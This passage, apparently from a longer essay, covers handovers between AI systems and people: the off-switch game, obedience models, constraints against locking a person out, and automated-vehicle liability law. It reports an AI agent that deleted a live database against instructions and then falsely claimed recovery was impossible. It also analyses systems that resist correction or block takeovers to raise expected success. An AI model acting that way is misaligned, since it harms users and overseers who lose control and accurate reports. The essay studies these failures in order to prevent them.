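This result complicates a duty that relies on a partner model, because the model is meant to predict the partner's mistakes. But the off-switch game concerns mistakes about whether to intervene, while a takeover value mostly reflects what happens after the person takes over. A driver may be right that the car is heading for the wrong hospital and still be bad at merging into fast traffic. If the system treats the poor merging as evidence of poor judgement, it will ignore a correction it needs. A partner model should therefore estimate separately how often the person is right to step in and how well they then perform.

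The analysis also explains the error in the two-route calculation. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that if the robot models the person as a chance event unrelated to the plan's value, waiting never beats the better of the other two choices. A partner model that predicts how often people take over, but not why, has the same flaw.

Makers cannot solve the problem by making a system as uncertain as possible. In the model, giving the robot more uncertainty than the evidence warrants strengthens its incentive to wait but makes it less useful, and the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from. The result also assumes that the person's decision is the robot's only source of information about the plan's value. Critch and Krueger, in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, cite Carey (2017), who shows that a system may still resist correction if its makers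 specify its uncertainty badly.

### Obeying a person whom the system may misunderstand

Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, studied robots that learn about a person from the person's orders. In their simulations, the person orders one of ten actions in each round, and the robot may obey or do something else. If the robot's model of the person is correct, the best learning robot does better on average than one that obeys every order, or equally well if the person never errs. Eventually it obeys an order only when the ordered action is the best one available. The more error-prone the person, the larger the robot's eventual advantage over the obedient one, but the more slowly it learns, because the orders reveal less.

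Milli and colleagues warn that a wrong model of what the person cares about can easily reverse this result. When the robot's model left out some of those things, the robot disobeyed too often and could do worse than if it had simply obeyed. When the model included irrelevant considerations, the robot obeyed more than it would have with a correct model, but it still did better than if it had obeyed blindly.

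A car could easily have such a gap in its model. Suppose it accounts for its driver's wish to arrive quickly and safely, but not for a carsick child in the back. When the driver takes the wheel to leave the motorway, the car records a mistake. After a few such trips, it rates the driver as erratic and gives less weight to the next takeover, even though the driver was right every time.

Milli and colleagues propose a test for whether a robot's model is missing considerations. The robot at first obeys every order and checks whether a model fitted to that order alone would recommend the same action. With the learning method they favour, it nearly always should. Frequent disagreement suggests that the model lacks something, so the robot keeps obeying. In simulations with a ten-order trial period, this robot did better than one without the test when considerations were missing, and equally well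 when none were.

They conclude that robots should eventually decide intelligently when to obey, but should err on the side of obedience while their models are unreliable. The simulated people's errors followed a mathematically convenient pattern that real people's errors may not follow. An order also covers only one action, whereas a takeover may leave the person with the rest of the task. Obedience is therefore a good default when a system decides whether to give up control, but it does not make the remaining task easier for the person.

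### Leaving the decision with the person

Makers can repair the instruction by separating two decisions that a single score combines. The person decides when to take over. The system chooses its own actions so that the person would have an adequate chance of success at any point:

maximise the expected result, subject to T(s) ≥ τ for every position s along the way

T(s) is the takeover value and τ is the minimum the makers accept. If τ is 0.80, the system cannot take route A, whose takeover value is 0.40, so it takes route B.

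The constraint alone does not rule out a lockout, since the system could take route B and still gain 1.6 points by keeping the partner out. The makers also have to exclude any action meant to prevent a takeover, and to calculate expected results with a fixed takeover rate, so that the system gains nothing by lowering it. They should also fix τ in advance. If the system could relax the limit whenever it expected few takeovers, it would again gain by making them rarer, because that would make route A available.

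Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, has called for a similar separation. Constantin (2026) reports in *Nadella wants an emergency brake for AI models that may be compromised* that he wants the controls on what a model can reach and do to sit outside the model, and an authorised person to always be able to "pause or shut down a model mid-task". If the stop control is outside the planner, the person's freedom to intervene does not depend on whether the planner's calculation favours it.

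Microsoft had published a draft code of conduct for its own models the month before. *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026) describes a 37-page document meant to guide model development in 2027 and beyond. *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (THE Journal, 2026) reports that the code ranks human control above finishing a task. Models must accept shutdown, and must fail a task rather than work around the rules. This ranking rules out the trade in the two-route table, where 6.6 points of expected success were enough to justify a lockout.

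The drawback of this repair is that route B succeeds five percentage points less often than route A if nobody takes over. For the surgical robot that hands over in one operation in twenty, a strict limit would rule out the newer technique even though patients do better with it overall. The makers and the hospital, who can be held accountable for the trade-off, could agree on a lower limit for that operation.

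The person will also sometimes take over when they shouldn't. At a takeover value of 0.80, one takeover in five ends in failure. The system may say that it expects trouble and, if there is time, ask for confirmation, but then it has to give way. With the imperfect predictor from the earlier example, refusing every flagged handover would prevent 40 failures in 1,000 but turn away 95 people who would have coped.

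Critch and Krueger warn that too much deference can also be catastrophic. If an AI system shut down a city's electrical grid on one person's order, people could die. The operator could require two people to approve such an order. This would limit each person's power without leaving the system to judge the order.

Someone who is free to take over still has to know when to do it. Yan, Roze and colleagues (2026), in *When Should a Human Take Back Control?*, study this decision for AI agents whose errors tend to cluster. In records of coding agents, models that used the history of errors predicted later errors better than models that ignored it, although the test sessions contained only 52 errors. In simulations, a policy that used this history to switch between human and AI control did better than leaving either in control throughout. A display of recent errors might therefore help a person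 decide when to step in. But Yan and colleagues assume that the human is costly and reliable, whereas the constraint exists because a human partner may be neither ready nor able to take over.

### When every position is beyond the person

Sometimes no available course meets the limit. After both engines of an aircraft fail, for example, every position the aircraft can reach may be too hard for the person on board to handle. The planner then can't use the limit to choose a course, so the system's makers have to choose a fallback beforehand.

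Choosing the position with the highest takeover value can be a poor fallback. Suppose course X succeeds 90% of the time if the system continues and 10% if the person takes over, while course Y succeeds 70% of the time if the system continues and 30% if the person takes over. If the person takes over in one run in five, X succeeds 74% of the time overall and Y 62%. The system should take X, tell the person how poor their chances would be if they took over, and move toward a position where the limit holds again.

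The estimates behind a lockout are least trustworthy in an emergency, which is also where the apparent case for one is strongest, at 16 percentage points on course X. The 737 MAX crew who saved their aircraft by cutting power to the stabiliser overruled a program that relied on a faulty sensor. A lockout meant to protect them from their own mistakes would have relied on the same false reading.

The toddler's case is different because a toddler should never have had the authority to take over. Milli and colleagues think a car should yield to an owner who finds it too fast for the snow, but should not let a child switch on manual driving by accident. Makers and lawmakers can decide in advance who may take over, and give a remote adult the power to stop the toddler's car. A drunk owner is harder to deal with, but a breath test before the trip, under a published rule, would at least let the owner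 know the terms and challenge the result. An owner could do neither if the car withdrew the owner's authority halfway round a bend based on its own forecast.

### What condition a stopped task is left in

A person's power to stop a system is less useful if stopping it does damage. Nadella's essay, *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era* (2026), does not specify what condition a task should be in after someone uses the emergency brake. A model that fails a task rather than break a rule may also leave half-finished work that somebody has to repair.

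Critch and Krueger addressed this in 2020 by treating shutdown as a special case of handoff, since a system that simply stops controlling a car or an aircraft may put people in great danger. They suggest counting a shutdown as safe if it leaves the task at a point where a person can carry on without danger, which is close to the readiness rule. They compare this to how a company documents each employee's duties, in a form that less experienced colleagues can follow, in case the employee falls ill.

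But the person who stops the system may not be able to continue the task. A security officer might halt an agent that is moving customer records from an old database to a new one, deleting each record from the old one after copying it. If the agent is 60% finished, neither database is complete, and the company may be unable to take orders until an engineer arrives. If the agent instead copied every record before switching databases, the old one would still work if someone stopped the agent during the copying. This takes more storage and perhaps more time. Makers should also set a minimum for the expected result if the system stops and nobody acts for a while. That result may differ greatly from the takeover value.

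The limits have to hold throughout the work, not only at planned handover points. Critch and Krueger quote the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned in 1960 that people and machines work on very different time scales. An agent may take dozens of steps between when a person notices a problem and when they press stop.

The person also needs an accurate account of what the system has done. Yan and colleagues recount a case from July 2025 in which a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a live database despite repeated instructions restricting changes, then wrongly reported that recovery was impossible. Anyone who took over and believed the report might have given up on data they could have restored. Constantin also reports Nadella's demand for "tamper-proof human readable evidence" of every meaningful action. Such evidence would help because the next person would not have to rely on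 the agent's own summary.

Critch and Krueger suggest testing whether people can continue from wherever a system stops by having early prototypes hand over to one or more other AI systems instead of a person. This requires few resources, but the chess engines that did badly with a weakened Stockfish show that such tests can be misleading when the stand-in makes the wrong kinds of mistakes. They also caution that a method that works between one car and one driver may fail in air traffic control, where several people would have to agree on who takes over what.

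## Who answers for a failure after a handover

Leaving a task in good order helps whoever takes over, but some people will still fail, and their failures may hurt others. Suppose a car hands control to its driver three seconds before a sharp bend, and the driver brakes too late and hits a cyclist. The driver made the last mistake, but the car's planner had chosen the road and the moment of the handover.

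Whether the driver or the car's maker is responsible depends partly on what "responsible" means. *Causal responsibility* belongs to anyone whose conduct contributed to the crash. Both contributed here, because the car would have missed the cyclist if the handover had come earlier or the driver had braked sooner. *Moral responsibility* means deserving blame. *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual conditions for it, which are that a person helped cause the outcome and understood the situation well enough. *Legal responsibility* means having to pay compensation or face punishment.

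The three do not always occur together. A manufacturer may owe compensation for a defective product even if nobody there was to blame. A driver who reads messages at the wheel deserves some blame even if no accident follows, but owes nobody compensation. Current law treats AI systems as property, so the candidates for legal responsibility are the partner, the maker and the deployer.

### When a later mistake relieves the party who set it up

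Almost any accident has many causes. When a car hits a cyclist, one of them is the cyclist's decision to go out that day. Lawyers therefore need a way to decide which causes count legally. One is the idea of an *intervening act*, a later event that breaks the connection between someone's earlier conduct and the harm.

The classic account is H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré's *Causation in the Law* (1959), which holds that a later human act relieves the earlier party of responsibility for the harm if the act is free, deliberate and informed. In one example, someone throws a lit cigarette into bracken, and just as the flames are dying, a second person pours petrol on them. Hart and Honoré say that the second person caused the resulting forest fire, but that the smoker would have caused it if an ordinary breeze had revived the flames instead.

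A driver who took the wheel and deliberately aimed at an enemy would be like the person with the petrol. The driver who brakes late before the bend is much closer to the breeze, because there was no time to choose anything. English judges reached a similar result in *Scott v Shepherd* (1773). Shepherd threw a lit firework into a market, two people in turn threw it away from where it had landed, and it exploded in Scott's face. The court held Shepherd liable because the other two had only reacted to the danger he had created.

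Responsibility is harder to assign when the human is careless. A driver who finishes a text message instead of responding to an alert has chosen to text but not to crash. The American *Restatement (Second) of Torts* (1965), a summary of case law that many courts follow, covers this in section 449. If a person's conduct is negligent partly because someone else is likely to act in a certain way, that act does not relieve the negligent person of liability.

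This rule fits handovers well. The objection to the road with the sharp bend was that the driver would probably fail there, so a maker that ignored this risk can hardly describe the failure afterwards as an unexpected interruption. A good partner model weakens that defence further, because its forecasts are evidence of what the maker knew. Leaving the model out does not legally excuse the maker either.

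Even if the driver's mistake does not relieve the maker of liability, the maker may not have to bear the whole loss, because most legal systems can divide it between two careless parties. The intervening-act rule only determines whether the maker remains liable at all.

### Wrong moves in sudden danger

The other half of the question is whether the driver did anything wrong, and maritime law has an old answer. On the evening of 3 September 1878, the paddle steamer *Princess Alice*, full of day trippers, turned across the path of the collier *Bywell Castle* on the Thames. In the last moments the collier turned the wrong way, and the ships collided, killing more than 600 people.

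In *The Bywell Castle* (1879), the trial judge blamed both ships for the collision, but the Court of Appeal blamed only the *Princess Alice*. It held that when one ship's wrong manoeuvre puts another in extreme danger, the second ship is not at fault for failing to respond with perfect skill and presence of mind. Lord Justice James said that nobody has a right to expect men to be more than ordinary men.

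American courts apply much the same idea on land, where it is called the *sudden emergency doctrine*. The *Restatement* treats an emergency that calls for a rapid decision as one factor in judging whether the person acted reasonably. Courts in some states have stopped giving juries a separate instruction on the doctrine, reasoning that the ordinary test already takes the circumstances into account.

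The doctrine does not help people who created the emergency themselves. A driver who was supposed to watch the road but was looking at a phone helped cause the emergency, so they have a weaker excuse than a driver who was watching and had three seconds to react. A driver who was legally allowed to watch a film while the car drove has a stronger excuse than the phone user, although both were equally unprepared.

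The same limit applies to the maker. The *Restatement* states explicitly that reasonable behaviour after an emergency has begun does not excuse the negligence that produced it. If the car should have been on another road, or should have handed over a kilometre earlier, the maker cannot defend itself by showing that the car braked as hard as it could in its last second of control.

### The moral crumple zone

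Public blame often does not follow these distinctions. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that the human operator of an automated system may take the blame for its failures, which protects the reputation of the technology and its makers. She named this a *moral crumple zone* after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

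One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447. In 2009, ice blocked its airspeed sensors over the Atlantic and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots pulled the nose up until the aircraft stalled, and all 228 people on board died. Their actions were wrong, but they had taken over suddenly, at night and with unreliable instruments, from automation that normally left them little to do. Elish objects to accounts that end with "pilot error" and leave out how the pilots came to be in that position.

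The term is easy to overuse, because an operator who gets most of the blame may deserve it. It describes an injustice only when the blame is out of proportion to the control the operator actually had.

In *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes that they cannot reasonably avoid* (2022), Beckers and colleagues tested whether people make this adjustment. They gave 250 people a story about a car that had driven itself successfully for a long time, then suddenly prompted its driver to take over. The driver failed and the car crashed. The story had five versions, each read by 50 people. In one, the driver was attentive. In the other four, the driver had been distracted for seconds or for minutes, either by choosing to do something else or because their mind had wandered.

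The readers rated a distracted driver's awareness about 31 points lower on a 100-point scale than an attentive driver's, and they thought that less aware drivers were less able to take control. Yet they gave distracted drivers about 10 points more responsibility, and the drivers' reduced ability shifted no blame to the car or its maker, which received roughly 65 and 56 points less than the driver. It made no significant difference whether the driver had decided to use the entertainment system or had involuntarily started thinking about dinner.

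*Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2019) described cases in which a human and a machine shared control of a car and a pedestrian died. If only one of the two had made an error, people put more blame on that one, whether human or machine. If both had, they blamed the machine less. This reduction appears when there is also a human to blame, as there nearly always is after a handover, so it does not come from a general reluctance to blame machines.

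Newer experiments find a similar pattern in office work. Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, had people read about a two-member bank team that handled loans and made a harmful mistake. The story did not reveal which member had caused it. The first member was human, and the second was either an AI system or another person. Participants rated the first member's responsibility from 0 to 100, sometimes while imagining they were that member.

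| Participants | The mistake | Whom they rated | With an AI teammate | With a human teammate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 302 | Discrimination | Themselves | 47.8 | 40.8 |
| 602 | Irresponsible lending | Someone else | 65.6 | 51.4 |
| (same study) | Filing error | Someone else | 65.0 | 53.8 |
| 296 | Irresponsible lending | Themselves | 58.9 | 48.5 |
| 601 | Discrimination | Someone else | 64.1 | 55.1 |
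| (same study) | Discrimination | Themselves | 55.6 | 45.3 |

When the teammate was an AI, participants rated the human's responsibility 7 to 14 points higher. They did so even when rating themselves, despite people's usual tendency to shift blame. Nyilasy and colleagues found that perceived autonomy accounted for the effect. Participants saw the AI as working within limits set by others, and the human as having real discretion. The researchers did not preregister their plans, and imagining a mistake at a bank is very different from making one, but the effect appeared in all four studies.

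Faas and colleagues put 274 participants through something closer to a real handover. The participants supervised a simulated delivery drone through ten critical situations. When an alarm sounded, they had up to seven seconds to choose what the drone should do. An AI system left them six, four, two or one of the possible actions. On the last flight, the drone crashed no matter what they chose.

Participants with one available action felt much less responsible than those with two or six, who did not differ significantly from each other. A second button was enough to make people feel responsible for a crash that neither button could have prevented. Their feeling is understandable, because they could not have known this at the time. The result also shows that a designer could make a supervisor feel most of the guilt by offering a nominal choice. Faas and colleagues call such options "pseudo-choices"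 and argue that they should not count as human oversight.

### Why a pattern of blame does not settle who deserves it

These experiments measure what people think, and people can be mistaken about the facts. Four-fifths of the participants in the 2022 driving study rarely or never drove a partly automated car. Nobody told them that long supervision makes most people inattentive. They may have compared the driver in the story with a driver in an ordinary car, who can stay attentive much more easily.

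The ratings can also combine different kinds of responsibility, because Beckers and colleagues deliberately asked about it in a broad sense that covered causal, legal and moral responsibility and the duties of a role. A participant who gave the driver 90 points may have meant only that drivers are supposed to watch the road. Many of the written comments were of this kind, and mentioned the manual or the driver's decision to use such a car.

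That decision is the best argument for the participants' view. We blame drunk drivers even when they could not have braked in time, because they could have chosen not to drink. Philosophers call this *tracing*: blame for an unavoidable failure goes back to an earlier, avoidable choice. A driver who opened the entertainment system chose the distraction, so tracing seems to justify blaming them.

Tracing blame to an earlier choice works less well for the driver whose mind wandered. That driver's only earlier choice was to use the automation at all, which deserves blame only if the driver knew that half an hour of uneventful driving might leave them unable to respond. Most drivers don't know this, but the maker does, or could learn it from decades of research. If blame belongs to whoever could have foreseen the failure while it was still avoidable, it will often go past the driver to the maker.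 The participants in the experiment traced it only as far as the driver.

Awad and colleagues concluded from their results that court cases alone may fail to make shared-control cars safe enough if juries, like the public, tend to blame the machine less when both it and the driver have made mistakes. In that case, regulators may have to set the standards.

### Benavides v. Tesla

A federal jury in Miami considered such a case in 2025. One evening in April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with its Autopilot driver-assistance system on. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The road ended at a T-junction with a stop sign and a flashing red light. The car went straight through at about 60 miles an hour and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, who had been standing beside the Tahoe, and seriously injured her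 boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

Autopilot is an assistance system, so McGee was legally driving throughout and was supposed to step in whenever necessary. Strictly speaking, there was therefore no handover. He also had his foot on the accelerator, which stopped the system's cruise control from braking. Tesla argued that he alone was at fault and that no car of that time would have prevented the crash.

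The plaintiffs argued that Tesla should have expected McGee's inattention, because it let drivers turn on Autopilot outside the limited-access highways it was designed for and its publicity encouraged them to trust it too much. On this account, Autopilot was helping to drive towards a position that it could not handle and that McGee, after miles of reliable steering, was not ready to handle either.

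The jury found that the car had a defective design and that Tesla had failed to warn adequately. It put 67% of the responsibility on McGee and 33% on Tesla. It set compensation at $129 million, of which Tesla's share was

0.33 × $129 million ≈ $42.6 million

and added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla, for a total of about $243 million. McGee had settled with the plaintiffs before the trial. In February 2026 the judge, Beth Bloom, refused to overturn the verdict. Tesla had already said that it would appeal.

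As in the experiments, the human got most of the blame. But these jurors heard roughly three weeks of evidence, including evidence about the design, and found the maker substantially at fault even though the driver was obviously careless. We would expect this result from the *Restatement*'s rule on foreseeable acts. The case is weaker evidence about drivers who had no real chance to avoid a crash, because McGee could have left his phone on the floor.

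### Products that people foreseeably misuse

A maker's usual defence is that the partner used the product wrongly, but product liability law limits this defence to misuse that the maker could not reasonably foresee. For American courts, the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998) adds that a warning is no substitute for a safer design that is reasonably available and would remove a significant risk. For example, a message telling drivers to stay alert would not be enough if the maker could reasonably have kept the system from operating on roads where inattention is deadly.

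The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and expressly includes software. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the maker was negligent. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect, given its reasonably foreseeable use and other factors.

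The directive's recitals, which explain how to read it, include some misuse under this heading, such as when a machine's user loses concentration. A driver whose attention drifts after half an hour of automated driving closely matches that example. The recitals also state that warnings cannot make an otherwise defective product safe.

Under the directive, if a defect and a third party's mistake together cause damage, the maker still owes the victim the full amount. The cyclist could therefore claim everything from the maker of a defective car, however badly the driver had braked, and the maker could then try to recover part of it from the driver under national law. If the driver is hurt instead, a court may reduce the compensation for the driver's own fault, possibly to nothing. Florida law, by contrast, generally makes each party pay only its own share, which is why Tesla did not owe the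 whole $129 million in compensation.

Proving a defect in a planner that weighs thousands of possible routes could be very difficult. European courts will be able to order a maker to disclose evidence. They will also be able to presume a defect if the maker does not comply or if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. The evidence could include a partner model's stored forecasts. If they showed a 60% chance of failure at this bend, the maker would have trouble arguing that the system was as safe as people were entitled to expect. Makers also have a defence for defects that nobody could have discovered with the scientific knowledge of the time, but it is of little use against a hazard as well documented as inattentive supervision.

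### Human oversight in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, also from 2024, sets requirements that apply before any harm occurs. For uses it classes as high-risk, such as recruitment, credit scoring and many medical devices, Article 14 requires makers to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. The people overseeing it must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of their tendency to rely on it too much, override it, and stop it in a safe state. Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

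Article 9 sets an order for dealing with foreseeable risks, including those from foreseeable misuse. Makers must first eliminate or reduce these risks through design as far as technically feasible, then control those that remain, and then inform and train users. They must also consider how much knowledge and experience they can expect users to have. Article 9 does not mention takeover values, but a hospital robot that regularly left surgeons in positions they could not handle would be hard to reconcile with it.

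EU lawmakers agreed in 2026 to delay these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The duties do not apply directly to cars and aircraft, which have their own safety legislation. The Act gives injured people no claim for compensation. The European Commission proposed a separate directive on liability for AI but withdrew it in 2025, so victims have to rely on product liability and national law.

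The Act could produce moral crumple zones if makers read it carelessly. Faas and colleagues found that restricting supervisors' choices improved their decisions only when it left them a single action. A company could be tempted to keep a person in that role only because the law requires one. Faas and colleagues question whether human oversight makes sense there, since the person adds nothing to safety but can still be blamed.

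### How long a driver has to take over

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires every authorised self-driving vehicle to have a company or individual that answers for how it drives. If the vehicle needs a person inside who can take over, that person is a "user-in-charge" while the system drives. Users-in-charge must stay awake, sober and in the driving seat, but they do not need to monitor the driving. The Scottish Law Commission, whose joint report with its English and Welsh counterpart led to the Act, had reached the same conclusion.

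The vehicle hands over control by issuing a "transition demand". The UK government's *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework* sets out the requirements for this process. The demand must be perceptible to anyone who might legally be in charge, including people with disabilities. The vehicle must keep driving safely and legally long enough for the person to prepare and take control. When that period ends, it must alert them again, and if they have still not responded, it must deal with the situation safely.

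The Act protects users-in-charge from prosecution for the way the vehicle drives. The protection can continue after a handover if the offence results from something the vehicle did earlier and careful, competent driving could not have avoided it. Our driver with three seconds before the bend might well qualify. This immunity resembles the *Bywell Castle* rule but is stricter. The old rule excuses a wrong manoeuvre even where a right one existed, because ordinary people panic, whereas a startled driver who misses a slim chance to avoid the offence may lose the British immunity. The driver could still argue that the mistake was not careless in the circumstances.

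The protection ends with the transition period. A user-in-charge who ignores the demand becomes responsible for what the vehicle does next, except where the vehicle fails to deal safely with the lack of response. The Act leaves the length of the period to later rules. An earlier UN regulation on automated lane keeping, No. 157, sets a minimum of ten seconds. That is more than enough for the average driver in the takeover studies, though some drivers took much longer when nothing was urgent. The government has asked for evidence on whether the demand should vary with the situation and with the person in charge. If it did, road traffic law would include something like a partner model.

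### When nobody responds

The UN rules of 24 June 2026 apply to systems that do all the driving under defined conditions, including those that need a "fallback user". If that user does not respond, the vehicle must bring itself to the "mitigated risk condition" that AUTOCRYPT describes. UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, a proposal discussed at the UN body responsible for the rules, describes the expected result as a full stop with the parking brake on, perhaps with hazard lights. How the vehicle gets there may vary with the situation and the vehicle's capabilities.

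A stopped car can be a hazard. *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), from the engineering association SAE, therefore proposes clarifying that vehicles must aim for a safe location when they leave the conditions they can handle, whether or not they have a fallback user. Otherwise, a maker might accept a worse stopping place, assuming that a human is there to help.

The rules contain few fixed thresholds. According to UNECE's *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations*, they rely more on audited safety management, a documented safety case and monitoring in service than on pass-or-fail tests. The draft that the UK government examined set no minimum transition period and left makers to justify their own. This lets a maker adapt the period to real drivers, but it makes the decision depend heavily on the maker's evidence. A safety case based on attentive volunteers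 who had just practised a takeover would overestimate how well ordinary drivers take over.

Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that the rules consist of a UN Regulation, which is binding in places that apply it, such as the EU and Japan, and a parallel Global Technical Regulation, a template that countries such as the United States and China can choose to adopt. The binding regulation is still pending until the end of January 2027. The formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives countries six months to object, and the regulation will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of them do so. UN News, by contrast, expected the framework to enter into force about a month after the vote.

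One safeguard against foreseeable misuse that Inside Global Tech mentions is disabling the manual controls while the system is driving. This might stop a passenger from knocking the wheel, but it would also lock the driver out. Regulation No. 157, by contrast, lets the driver override the system at any time.

None of this covers assistance systems like Autopilot, which have separate UN rules. The European Transport Safety Council, a road-safety organisation, criticises those rules in *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules*. Its automation specialist, Frank Mütze, points out that the car may do more and more of the driving while the human remains fully responsible in law. Drivers therefore have the least legal protection when they use the systems that depend most on their attention.

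### Systems that let go just before a crash

A rule that makes the maker answer while the system is active leaves unclear who answers when the system shuts off just before a crash. In 2022 the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, reported on 16 crashes in which Teslas had hit emergency vehicles or other vehicles at emergency scenes. On average, Autopilot had given up control less than a second before the impact. A system may reasonably shut off when it can no longer handle the situation, so this need not have been a way to avoid responsibility. But it left those drivers far less time than people typically need to take over.

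China is now considering a rule of this kind. On 25 August 2026, its legislature gave a first reading to a revised Road Traffic Safety Law with a chapter on automated vehicles. Wu (2026), in *自动驾驶首次被写入法律，车企承担激活状态下违法责任*, reports that the maker or importer would answer for traffic violations while automated driving is active. If the system is off or the car has only driver assistance, the ordinary rules for drivers would apply. Wu describes a system that switches off just before an accident as a borderline case that regulators still have to clarify. On a literal reading, the driver could be liable for running a red light even if the system had driven the car up to the light and switched off just before the violation.

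The evidence will matter as much as the rule. *自动驾驶激活状态下违法 由汽车生产企业、进口企业接受处理* (Liu, 2026) quotes Ji Xuehong, a car-industry researcher who wants vehicles to keep tamper-proof records of whether the system was active, when the driver took over, and the car's speed and control signals. Ji also thinks carmakers should carry more of the burden of proof, because they have the data and drivers usually do not. The records could also protect an honest carmaker, for example by showing that a driver had ignored repeated requests to take over.

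A law could avoid the problem by looking further back than the moment of impact. NHTSA requires companies to report certain crashes if the system was active at any time in the 30 seconds before them. That rule only covers data collection, and a fixed window would be a crude way to assign fault. It would treat a driver who had 25 seconds on a straight road the same as one who had five seconds before a hidden bend, although the first had a fair chance and the second may not have. The British test is better suited to assigning fault because it connects the offence first to what the vehicle did earlier and then to what good driving could still have achieved.

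The Chinese draft concerns violations, and other rules govern compensation. Legal Daily's *当汽车越来越智能，谁为方向盘上的风险买单* (2026), a discussion among lawyers, still described the law as a draft on 28 November. It also explains the Supreme People's Court's guidance on AI disputes. If a defect in an assistance system and a driver's fault together cause an injury, the victim can sue both responsible parties, and each pays according to their share. This would apply if a driver fell asleep with their hands off the wheel and the system failed to sound its alarm. Buyers can also bring claims against sellers who misled them by passing off driver assistance as automated driving.

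The same court has been strict with drivers who bypass the safeguards. In a case it published as guidance, a drunk man surnamed Wang switched on his car's assistance system in September 2025, used a device to defeat its driver monitoring, and went to sleep in the passenger seat. The car stopped in the road and blocked traffic. He received a month and a half of detention and a fine of 4,000 yuan for dangerous driving. Under the judgment, whoever activates such a system is still the driver. That seems right for Wang, who created the danger on purpose, but much less obviously fair to someone who followed the rules, watched the road for an hour and then had one second to respond.

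### Avoiding, warning and paying

A legal rule can require the maker to keep the partner out of a bad position, to warn the partner in time, or to pay afterwards. Most of these rules combine two of these requirements.

| Rule | What it mainly asks of the maker | State in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Florida product liability, as in *Benavides* | Pay a share of the loss if the design or the warnings were inadequate | In force; verdict upheld by the trial judge |
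| EU Product Liability Directive | Pay in full for a defect, even if a third party also made a mistake | Covers products marketed after 9 December 2026 |
| EU AI Act | Avoid risks through design where feasible, then control them, then inform and train | High-risk duties start in December 2027 and August 2028 |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act | Warn in time, keep driving meanwhile, and cope if nobody responds | Passed in 2024; detailed rules still to come |
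| UN Regulation on automated driving | Check that the user is ready, and stop safely if not | Open to objections until the end of January 2027 |
| China's draft road traffic law | Answer for violations while the system is active | First reading in August 2026 |

The AI Act comes closest to requiring a system to avoid positions its human partner cannot handle, but its oversight rules do not apply directly to cars. The British and UN rules mainly regulate the handover and what happens if it fails, rather than the choices that lead up to it. AUTOCRYPT notes that the UN framework leaves route planning outside the driving task it regulates. A car could therefore meet every requirement for a transition demand and still routinely choose the road with the worst handovers.

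Liability can fill part of this gap, because a maker that has to pay for the harm that bad positions cause has a reason to avoid them. The reason is stronger when the maker pays a larger share of the harm. Suppose that failed handovers cause an average of €60 of harm per car each year, and that a better route planner would prevent all of it at a cost to the maker of €30 per car. The change is worthwhile, but a maker that expects to pay a third of the harm would save only €20 and so lose €10. A maker that has to pay the full amount would gain €30.

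Punitive damages can change this calculation. In *Benavides*, the jury put only a third of the responsibility on Tesla, but the company owed almost 1.9 times the whole compensation award. At that rate, the €60 of harm would cost the maker about €113, more than enough to pay for the better planner. But few crashes lead to such a verdict, and a maker choosing a route planner years earlier cannot know which ones will.
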